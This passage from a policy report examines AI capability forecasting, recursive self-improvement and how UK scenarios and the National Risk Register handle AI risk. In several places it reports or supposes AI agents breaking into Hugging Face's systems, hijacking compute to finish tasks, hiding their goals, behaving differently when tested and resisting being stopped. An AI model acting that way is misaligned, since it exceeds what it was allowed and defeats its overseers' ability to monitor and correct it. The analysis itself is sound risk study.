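Even a perfect time horizon would describe only the kinds of task tested. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues had conceded much of the first point. They found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

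OpenAI and Google have since published internal figures. Naam uses them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that AI is 80 per cent reliable only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations based on METR's data give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

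Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same adjustment would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that this can explain a tenfold difference. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is, which is a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's time.

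Naam also argues, more importantly for extrapolation, that progress on real work is much slower than forecast. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

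Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. An attacker who can try many times benefits from agents that are better at hard tasks, even if they often fail, while a company that wants to replace an employee needs agents that are reliable at easy tasks. OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work, from 79 per cent success at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing some of the code for running models.

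### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, which is some reason to trust them more than superforecasters on the pace of AI.

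METR's 2025 extrapolation may also have been too slow. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours by February 2028 even if it doubled every 196 days, and by January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. If the horizon in February 2026 was actually 5 hours, the slower rate gives late 2028, which is within their range.

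People close to the data have also been surprised by how much AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

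The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman within a few years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85 per cent by the end of August 2025. The best score rose from about 64 per cent at publication to about 75 per cent by then, roughly half the expected gain.

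The scenario's time horizons looked even further off. That August, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and that they couldn't see how any model would get there in time. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on this measure *AI 2027* was only a few months early.

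By November 2026, people disagreed about whether AI progress was behind or ahead of the scenario. Naam says its original curve overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. thezvi says the speed-up in AI research is several months ahead of it. Naam compares the scenario with everyday work at AI companies, and thezvi compares it with the pace of research at one company, so neither settles whether the scenario as a whole is on schedule. The team behind the scenario has since updated its forecasts.

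The median crowd forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI moved later while models kept beating benchmarks. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a forecaster can be impressed by a test score and still conclude that the remaining obstacles are larger than they had seemed. But the shift means that beating a benchmark early is weak evidence that general AI will also arrive early.

### Why the trend might continue, or not

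The main argument for extrapolation is that it has worked so far. Time horizons have grown from two seconds to 12 hours, which is more than 14 doublings, across models from several companies and through large changes in training methods. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Anyone who predicts a sudden stop should be able to explain why it would happen now.

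The case against extrapolating the trend is that nobody has a theory of why the horizon should double at a steady rate. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. If the horizon were following an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would be only about 1 per cent below a true exponential when it reached 12 hours. METR's interval for a 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the data could not reveal the coming slowdown.

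There are also specific reasons why the recent pace may not last. Companies have expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts. They could quickly increase its share of their computing while that share was small, but it can't keep multiplying. Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in METR's original tasks, so progress on those tasks may overstate progress elsewhere. However, AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time further.

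Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, is the usual precedent for extrapolating AI trends. It held for decades without a law of physics behind it, partly because the industry planned and invested to keep it going. But in 1975 Gordon Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two. Over ten years, that is the difference between a thousandfold increase and a 32-fold one, so people who rely on a trend's early rate can be wrong even if the trend continues.

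Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does. Increasing a model's time horizon from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than increasing it from 100 hours to 200. Exponential growth in time horizons therefore doesn't show that "capability" is growing exponentially. Governments can avoid some of this problem by forecasting when models will gain particular abilities, such as completing a simulated attack on a defended network. They could then check on the forecast date whether a model had done so.

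For now, extrapolation is most useful over short periods. Forecasts from the fits in the table differ by a factor of about two after six months and five after a year. That is close enough for deciding how difficult the next set of tests should be or how soon hospitals need to repair their software. A new law and a regulator to enforce it could easily take two years, and by then the forecasts differ by a factor of about twenty. Even on the slowest fit, the horizon nearly quadruples in a year, so anyone planning for AI to stay at its present level needs a reason to expect the trend to break.

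## Forecasting acceleration and its effects on society

Human researchers made most of the progress behind METR's trend, with little help from AI until recently. If AI does more of the research, the pace of progress will depend partly on how capable AI already is, and may depart from a curve fitted to earlier years. The AI Security Institute calls this shift of work to AI systems "AI R&D automation". In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human involvement.

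The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky thought the key issue was the return on reinvestment, or how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

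People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. A note by two of the paper's economists (METR, 2026) lists the rival meanings. Some people say it has begun once AI helps to improve AI at all. Others use the term only once the process needs no humans, or once growth is faster than exponential. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it has started.

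### How small differences grow

Suppose AI capability doubles in the first 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is:

12 × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

| q | Two doublings | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.6 months | 40 months | 54 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 26.4 months | 89 months | 312 months |

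When q is 1, growth is exponential, which need not be dramatic. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account paying 1 per cent interest, which never makes its owner suddenly rich. When q is 0.8, the total time never exceeds 60 months (12 ÷ 0.2), however many doublings there are. Capability would become infinite by month 60, when steady growth would have reached its fifth doubling. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as this kind of growth. In reality, something such as a shortage of chips or electricity would stop it first, but a great deal could happen before then.

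The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After 24 months, capability is about 24 per cent above the steady path at q = 0.8 and about 11 per cent below it at q = 1.2, while METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers a thirteenfold range. The many doublings before 2025 don't help much to distinguish the cases either, because the question is what happens once AI does a large share of the research.

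This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. The Decoder reports that the company has described a scenario in which progress stalls, but thinks it unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. At q = 1.2, the slowdown would be barely visible after two doublings, yet the tenth doubling would come 16 years later than on the steady path.

### What speeds research up and what slows it down

Automated coding and experiments lower q. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown.

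More code doesn't mean equally more progress. By June, people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a case of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone, the whole job gets only 1.85 times as fast:

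1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the pace, unless it also took over some of the other half.

Computing power may be the hardest limit to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand agents with good ideas would still have to share the same chips. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the computing allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

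The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements only produce gains in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms can't fully replace more chips.

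Ideas may also get harder to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that so far can reach only the low-hanging apples. In the speed contest that METR used to test its expenditure horizon, 82 improvements together produced a 33-fold speed-up, but according to The Decoder, people spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Some experiments are also slow no matter who designs them. If a training run takes six weeks, extra agents can start other runs but can't get this one's result any sooner. The economist Phil Trammell applies this concern to a world without human researchers in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).

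The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Yet when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is a reason to doubt that weak judgement will hold AI back for long.

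Because these forces act at different times, q is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts". If the software that runs calculations on AI chips is already 50 per cent efficient, for example, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress could speed up for a year while AI makes the easy improvements, then slow down. During that year, the data would look like the start of an explosion.

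### The companies' own figures

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which cites the AI Security Institute's November letter to the Prime Minister. The magazine adds that AI plays a substantial part in over 90 per cent of the research. Anthropic has also said that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with the rise in Claude's share, which measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve.

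OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The November letter put the figure at nearly six per researcher, up from about half a day at the start of the year. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

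Both companies sell the coding agents involved, and they chose what to measure and did the measuring themselves. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. High figures make good advertising, though they can also lead to regulation. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company published its numbers.

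### METR's outside assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

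Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* why the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and the index is Anthropic's own version of a public one. Naam found that reliability on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend, which is a further reason for caution, though the finding concerns a different company.

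Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, a 12-fold gain on half of the work could leave the whole less than twice as fast, as in the Amdahl example. They may also have overestimated the gain, since METR gathered the figure from informal polls and interviews.

METR and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. METR's interval includes both a twofold acceleration and smaller ones, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim to have found no sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

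Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the heavy redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important evidence.

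The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but METR's result doesn't establish that. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then held steady, q would return to 1, though each doubling would take less time than before. A continued speed-up is plausible, because METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a temporary one could look the same while it was under way.

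### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Anthropic kept adding staff and chips while its progress sped up. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that would keep speeding up even if those inputs stopped growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Improvements can come more often because more people and machines are working on them, even while each one takes more effort.

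The condition depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Let E be the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement to the level of the algorithms, counting the help that comes from more capable AI. If E is constant and the other inputs stay fixed, it determines q:

q = 2^(1 − E)

Acceleration sustains itself when E is above 1, because q is then below 1. For example, a q of 0.8 corresponds to an E of about 1.32. In industries from farming to semiconductors, E has been well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI might be different because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then do more of the research.

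To check whether this has happened, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by 6.5 points. The unknown is x, the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point:

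1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which gives x > 0.15

One more point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. The economists assume that AI's contribution to productivity rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), less than the 15 per cent needed. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

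The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold, since OpenAI increased 100-fold in six months the share of its research computing that runs coding agents.

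The more recent claim of a 12-fold gain would work out at about 13 per cent per point if the internal model were 20 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet, a gap assumed here for illustration. But research also needs chips and data, so it speeds up less than staff productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say the effect of each point has been increasing. They don't think AI progress is self-sustaining yet, but can't rule out that it will be soon. That seems fair, though the numbers are too uncertain to give much reassurance about 2027.

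### From capability to the economy

Rapid progress in AI research could have little effect on most of the economy for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. Progress may be much faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so AI could become superhuman at speeding up its own training while remaining mediocre at running a hospital ward.

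The economic data of 2026 are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply about 0.6 per cent fewer employees. These changes are much smaller than the growth in time horizons.

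AI can improve quickly while its effect on the economy stays small, as a hypothetical example shows. If a fifth of firms use AI for a tenth of their work and save 30 per cent of the time on it, the whole economy saves 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent of its working time. If a better model doubles the saving on each task, the total is still only 1.2 per cent. Larger effects require more firms to use AI for more of their work, which may mean retraining staff, changing suppliers and settling who is liable for mistakes.

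Adoption also differs greatly between countries. In Anthropic's 2025 data, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. Richer countries generally used Claude more. The data cover only Claude, so they may miss people who use other chatbots.

Economic statistics can also understate AI's effects. Another 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenues. GDP leaves out most of that benefit.

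Governments should be careful about treating weak economic data as a sign that AI progress is slowing. AI companies fund much of their research with investors' money, so they can keep improving their models before most firms see any benefit. Employment and productivity figures may be among the last to show an acceleration.

### What counts as transformative

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A precise definition needs a numerical threshold, such as growth in world output of 30 per cent a year. That is roughly ten times the usual rate and would double the size of the economy in less than three years.

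Forecasters who expect dramatic change may have different events in mind. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the Singularity as a period of "utterly transformative economic growth", so fast that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. He gives no growth rate, so people could disagree about whether it had begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about capability in May 2026, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028.

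The event Clark forecasts could happen inside one company while the world economy was still growing at 3 per cent. Pethokoukis's definition requires the effects to reach everyone else. Clark's 60 per cent is therefore not a forecast of an economic transformation by 2028, which would also require an estimate of the delay between the two events.

In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple its rate by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. These figures are hard to compare with Clark's seemingly less cautious ones because they concern a different outcome and predate most of the evidence on automated research.

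### Harm without the delay

Criminals can use AI before the rest of the economy adopts it and before it is reliable enough for hospitals to use in diagnosis. They can also get capable models fairly soon, since AISI found that open-weight models closely follow the leading ones in cyber ability.

There are signs that this harm has begun. The Straits Times reports that the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. Burnham also described to MPs a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, which, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, refers to attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. Better detection or more reporting could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because it was so sudden.

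Defenders can also use AI and may find flaws before attackers do, but installing the repairs can take much longer than finding the flaws. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography in early December, after recent advances in code-breaking. This type of encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz linked the news to AI but was still waiting for the details. If someone found a quick way to break a common form of encryption, every organisation that relied on it would be exposed at once, including hospitals that need years to replace their equipment.

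## Scenarios and national risk registers

A hospital that needs years to replace its equipment has to choose what to buy now, though nobody can say how capable AI will be in 2030. British officials have two main tools for planning under such uncertainty: scenarios, which describe possible futures, and the National Risk Register, which scores possible emergencies by likelihood and impact.

In the town by the river, "the river will flood in 2031" is a prediction, and "a 1 in 100 chance each year" is a forecast. A planning scenario might have the river flood on a holiday weekend, with half the hospital's staff away and the main bridge closed. The council uses it to test whether the evacuation plan would still work, without claiming that this will happen or estimating how likely it is. A worst case is the most damaging event anyone can imagine, such as the dam bursting in the middle of that flood.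 Emergency planners usually prefer a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version that is still plausible.

### How officials build scenarios

Scenario writers look for critical uncertainties, which are very important questions whose answers are hard to predict. For example, the think tank CFG arranges its AI scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four possible worlds.

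*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how the Government Office for Science, which provides scientific advice to ministers, built its first AI scenarios from five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Staff gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, making 32 possible combinations. They compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

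The experts were not voting on likelihood, so the number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate how probable that kind is. For example, if one scenario in five ends in disaster, that does not mean the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

### The five scenarios of 2023

The UK government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) first set out the five scenarios, just before the Bletchley summit. For each scenario, the table gives two of the five scores that the office later published, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the scenario's closest equivalent in the office's 2026 update.

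| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Capability | Safety | Closest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 1 | Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big companies' narrow systems replace workers | 4 | 5 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, and so does crime | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
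| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company claims human-level AI that nobody can fully test | 5 | 4 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 4 | Slow Burn |

Every page of the 2023 paper is labelled "not a statement of government policy", which let officials report what experts thought, including on existential threats, without committing ministers to agree or act. The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that departments can use them to test their own. The office also left out largely favourable futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would require government action. The scenarios therefore don't cover the full range of what could happen.

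By late 2026, parts of several scenarios had come true, but no scenario had come true in full. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this. But the scenario sets such events in the late 2020s and has open-source developers releasing the agents. The agents of 2026 ran on leading companies' models, and most of the known incidents happened during tests. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, evaluators can't tell whether a system has recognised the test and is hiding something as a result. Testers already had to allow for this by 2026.

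The "Wild West" scenario was right that models from authoritarian states would spread. Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The scenario was less accurate about the frontier, where a few large companies still dominate. The "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scenario assumed that developers would turn to narrow systems, but the leading models became more general. Only about one in four British businesses used AI in 2026, and there is little firm evidence that AI caused the recent slowdown in entry-level hiring.

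Of the scenarios, *AI Disappoints* fits developments since then least well. It describes AI systems in 2030 that still struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close supervision, but by early 2026 models could complete some software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published new scenarios in June 2026, developed with AISI and Narayan's department. It added job losses as a sixth critical uncertainty, along with a more hopeful scenario, *Augmented Growth*, in which allied countries agree on safety standards and AI mostly helps workers. In *Take-Off*, the most serious of the five scenarios, AI automates its own development and the leading system hides its goals from the people who run it.

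The lowest capability score now means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In *Slow Burn*, which replaced *AI Disappoints*, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The scores are rough, though. *Slow Burn* scores 3 for access in the main text but 2 in an annex.

Two of the new scenarios assume that progress continues at about its present rate, and in both AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. The office cites METR's 12-hour time horizon for February 2026 and, in an annex, a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon at 50 per cent success would pass a month of work (167 hours) in about May 2028. The horizon at 80 per cent success starts at two or three hours, so it would pass a month in about the second half of 2029. With the four-month doubling time that AISI calculated,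 it would do so by early 2028. A department planning for 2028 should therefore know that "continued" progress in these scenarios is closer to the slow end of the measured trends.

### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar set of scenarios, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The four scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD describes the work as a contribution to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

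The main finding is that all four scenarios are plausible, with no odds given for any of them. According to The Northlines, a newspaper, they range from a plateau at about today's level to AI that broadly surpasses people, and experts had little confidence that they could predict which would happen. That is a good reason not to publish precise odds. But "plausible" is as vague as OpenAI's "cannot rule out", so a minister still doesn't know which scenario deserves the most attention.

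Four months later, the British office ruled out a plateau at the 2026 level. Even in its slowest scenario, AI improves well beyond that. The British view has held up better so far, because models kept improving through 2026. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than that of early 2026. The two sets of scenarios are not fully independent, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, is among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British ones.

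### How the National Risk Register scores a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register* is the public version of a larger, classified assessment. It covers risks that would substantially affect the country's safety, security or critical systems.

Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within a set period, which in the 2023 edition was two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. They also score the impact, counting deaths, economic costs, disruption to services and several other kinds of harm. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and together they give the risk its place on a matrix. The 2023 edition used these likelihood bands:

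| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The flood in the town by the river has a five-year chance of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent, so it would score 3 on this scale, just short of a 4. The dam has about a 0.05 per cent chance of bursting in five years, so it would score 1.

An event with a score of 4 can still be unlikely to happen. Telecoms Tech News reported that an earlier edition gave that score to a serious cyber-attack, which could kill up to 1,000 people and cost billions of pounds. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the most severe risks in the 2026 edition were a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, both with a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood.

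### Where AI appears

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis answered that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 edition called AI a chronic risk. Chronic risks are continuing pressures that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. The register's matrix is for acute risks, which are emergencies.

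The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks in seven themes. AI's effects are one of four entries under technology and cyber security, alongside changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, with seven new risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new scenarios for cyber-attacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and the police, and for a mass IT failure. The register also has a new section on interference in democracy. Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI, which is making cyber-attacks more sophisticated and more common. These accounts don't list loss of control over AI among the additions. The register came out three days after OpenAI's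 agents began attacking Hugging Face and two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the compilers couldn't have taken it into account.

"Chronic" is a reasonable label for lost jobs or growing dependence on chatbots, but not for AI agents disabling hospitals in a single night. That would be an acute emergency even if the conditions for it had built up over years.

### Scoring a loss of control

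If officials did write an entry for AI agents that spread through public networks and resist attempts to stop them, they would first have to choose a category. The 2023 method uses a two-year window for malicious threats and a five-year window for accidents. Either category is defensible, because the agents in the 2026 incidents broke into computers as an attacker would, but mostly because they had misunderstood their situation or were trying too hard to finish a task.

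Likelihood would be even harder to score. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20 per cent, which would score 4. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand would score it 1. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate the likelihood, so a single score would hide most of the disagreement.

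A survey by MIT FutureTech shows how hard it is to get a usable figure from experts. For each of 24 AI risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the period 2025 to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to 18 of the 24, assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They are surely not independent, which lowers the figure, and the experts' answers may also overstate the danger. An expert with no idea might give each level 20 points, which would count as a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. "Catastrophic" also included a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far more likely than the alternative threshold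 of a million deaths.

A five-year window also makes long-term dangers look small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that is just under 0.2 per cent for any five-year period, so human extinction would get the lowest likelihood score. If the danger grows as AI improves, the probability would be even lower in the first few periods. A long-term danger would therefore score low in the years when preparation needs to start.

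The impact scale also has a ceiling. In the 2023 edition, the top band for deaths began at about 1,000, so an attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed two million. This matters a lot for deciding how much to spend on prevention, though it may not matter for ordinary emergency planning, since both would be national disasters.

Finally, the register places each risk on the matrix separately. If attacks on water, hospitals and payments each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within the window, and were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent, which scores 1 for likelihood. But an AI model that finds a flaw in widely used software could help an attacker with all three. If a successful attack on the water system meant a 40 per cent chance of losing hospitals and payments too, the chance of losing all three at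 once would be 2 per cent, which scores 3.

### Criticism and reform

Some of these faults were known before AI became a prominent concern. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks criticised the government for looking only two years ahead, assessing risks one at a time and keeping too much secret. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the government and recommended using several scenarios for each risk and paying more attention to how risks affect one another. In 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 similarly found that Britain had relied too heavily on one worst-case scenario, a flu pandemic, and had then faced a different disease.

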